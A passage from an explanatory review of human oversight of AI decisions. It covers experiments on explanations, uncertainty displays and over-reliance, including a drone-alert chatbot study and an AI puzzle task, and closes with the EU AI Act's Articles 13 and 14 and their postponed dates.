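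Participants relied most on the evidence, which they reported using in 68% of decisions. It was one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time. The explanations may have added little because the evidence was so easy to access.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of explanations on a task closer to an operator's. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same information.

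| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%, so much of the gain could have come from agreeing more often. The low RSR supports this reading. When chatbot users started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their answer only about one time in nine. They still rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's. The researchers suggest that fluent replies made the advice easier to accept without checking the data.

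### Whether the operator can judge the hard cases

An uncertainty estimate can show an operator which cases are hard for the system. This helps only if the operator does better than the system on those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

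Suppose a system is right in 76 of 80 easy cases and 12 of 20 hard ones, a total of 88. It identifies the hard cases perfectly and hands them to an operator. If the operator gets 16 of them right, the total rises to 92. If the operator gets only 10 right, the total falls to 86, even though the uncertainty estimate is just as good.

An operator is more likely to outperform the system when they have information it lacks. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, people and the AI had the same information, and only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI.

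Poelitz and colleagues tested a task in which people did have information the AI lacked. An AI placed puzzle pieces according to a person's instructions, but only the person could see the target picture. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked what they would do after each move. The AI had chosen the wrong piece 64% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
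|---|---|---|
| AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt expressed on known errors | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People could not tell right moves from wrong ones from the usual message. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the target. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers added them only to moves they knew were wrong, which a real system could not do.

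Warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty were much less useful. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from marking moves at random. When they marked a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Because this comparison varies the accuracy of the warnings and keeps the wording the same, it supports the claim that a display can be no better than the estimate behind it more strongly than comparisons between separate studies do.

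A simple rule may sometimes use an uncertainty estimate better than a person can. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that takes the AI's answer when its top probability is well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this after the experiment, from the same students' answers, so the rule needs a new test.

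For the robot that closes its gripper short of the bowl, these results support showing a message the operator can check, such as "gripper closing, bowl not detected nearby", next to the camera image. If the operator can see the bowl between the fingers, the alarm is probably false. The operator cannot compare a policy failure score of 0.7 with the scene in this way. Nobody has yet tested such messages on robot operators.

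### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act make interpretation and oversight legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover:

- the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and how the provider measured it
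- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks
- where applicable, information that helps to explain or interpret the output
- where appropriate, performance for the groups of people on whom the system will be used
- the measures that support human oversight

If the instructions for the alarm above gave only its 90% detection rate, the deployer could not work out that most alarms were false. The deployer would also need the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common dangerous actions are.

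Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, and interpret, override and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions.

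Neither article requires a particular display format or sets a minimum for calibration or appropriate reliance. A provider could add a chatbot to help operators interpret the output, but this could make over-reliance worse, as it did in the drone study. Testing RSR as well as accuracy would reveal the problem.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.
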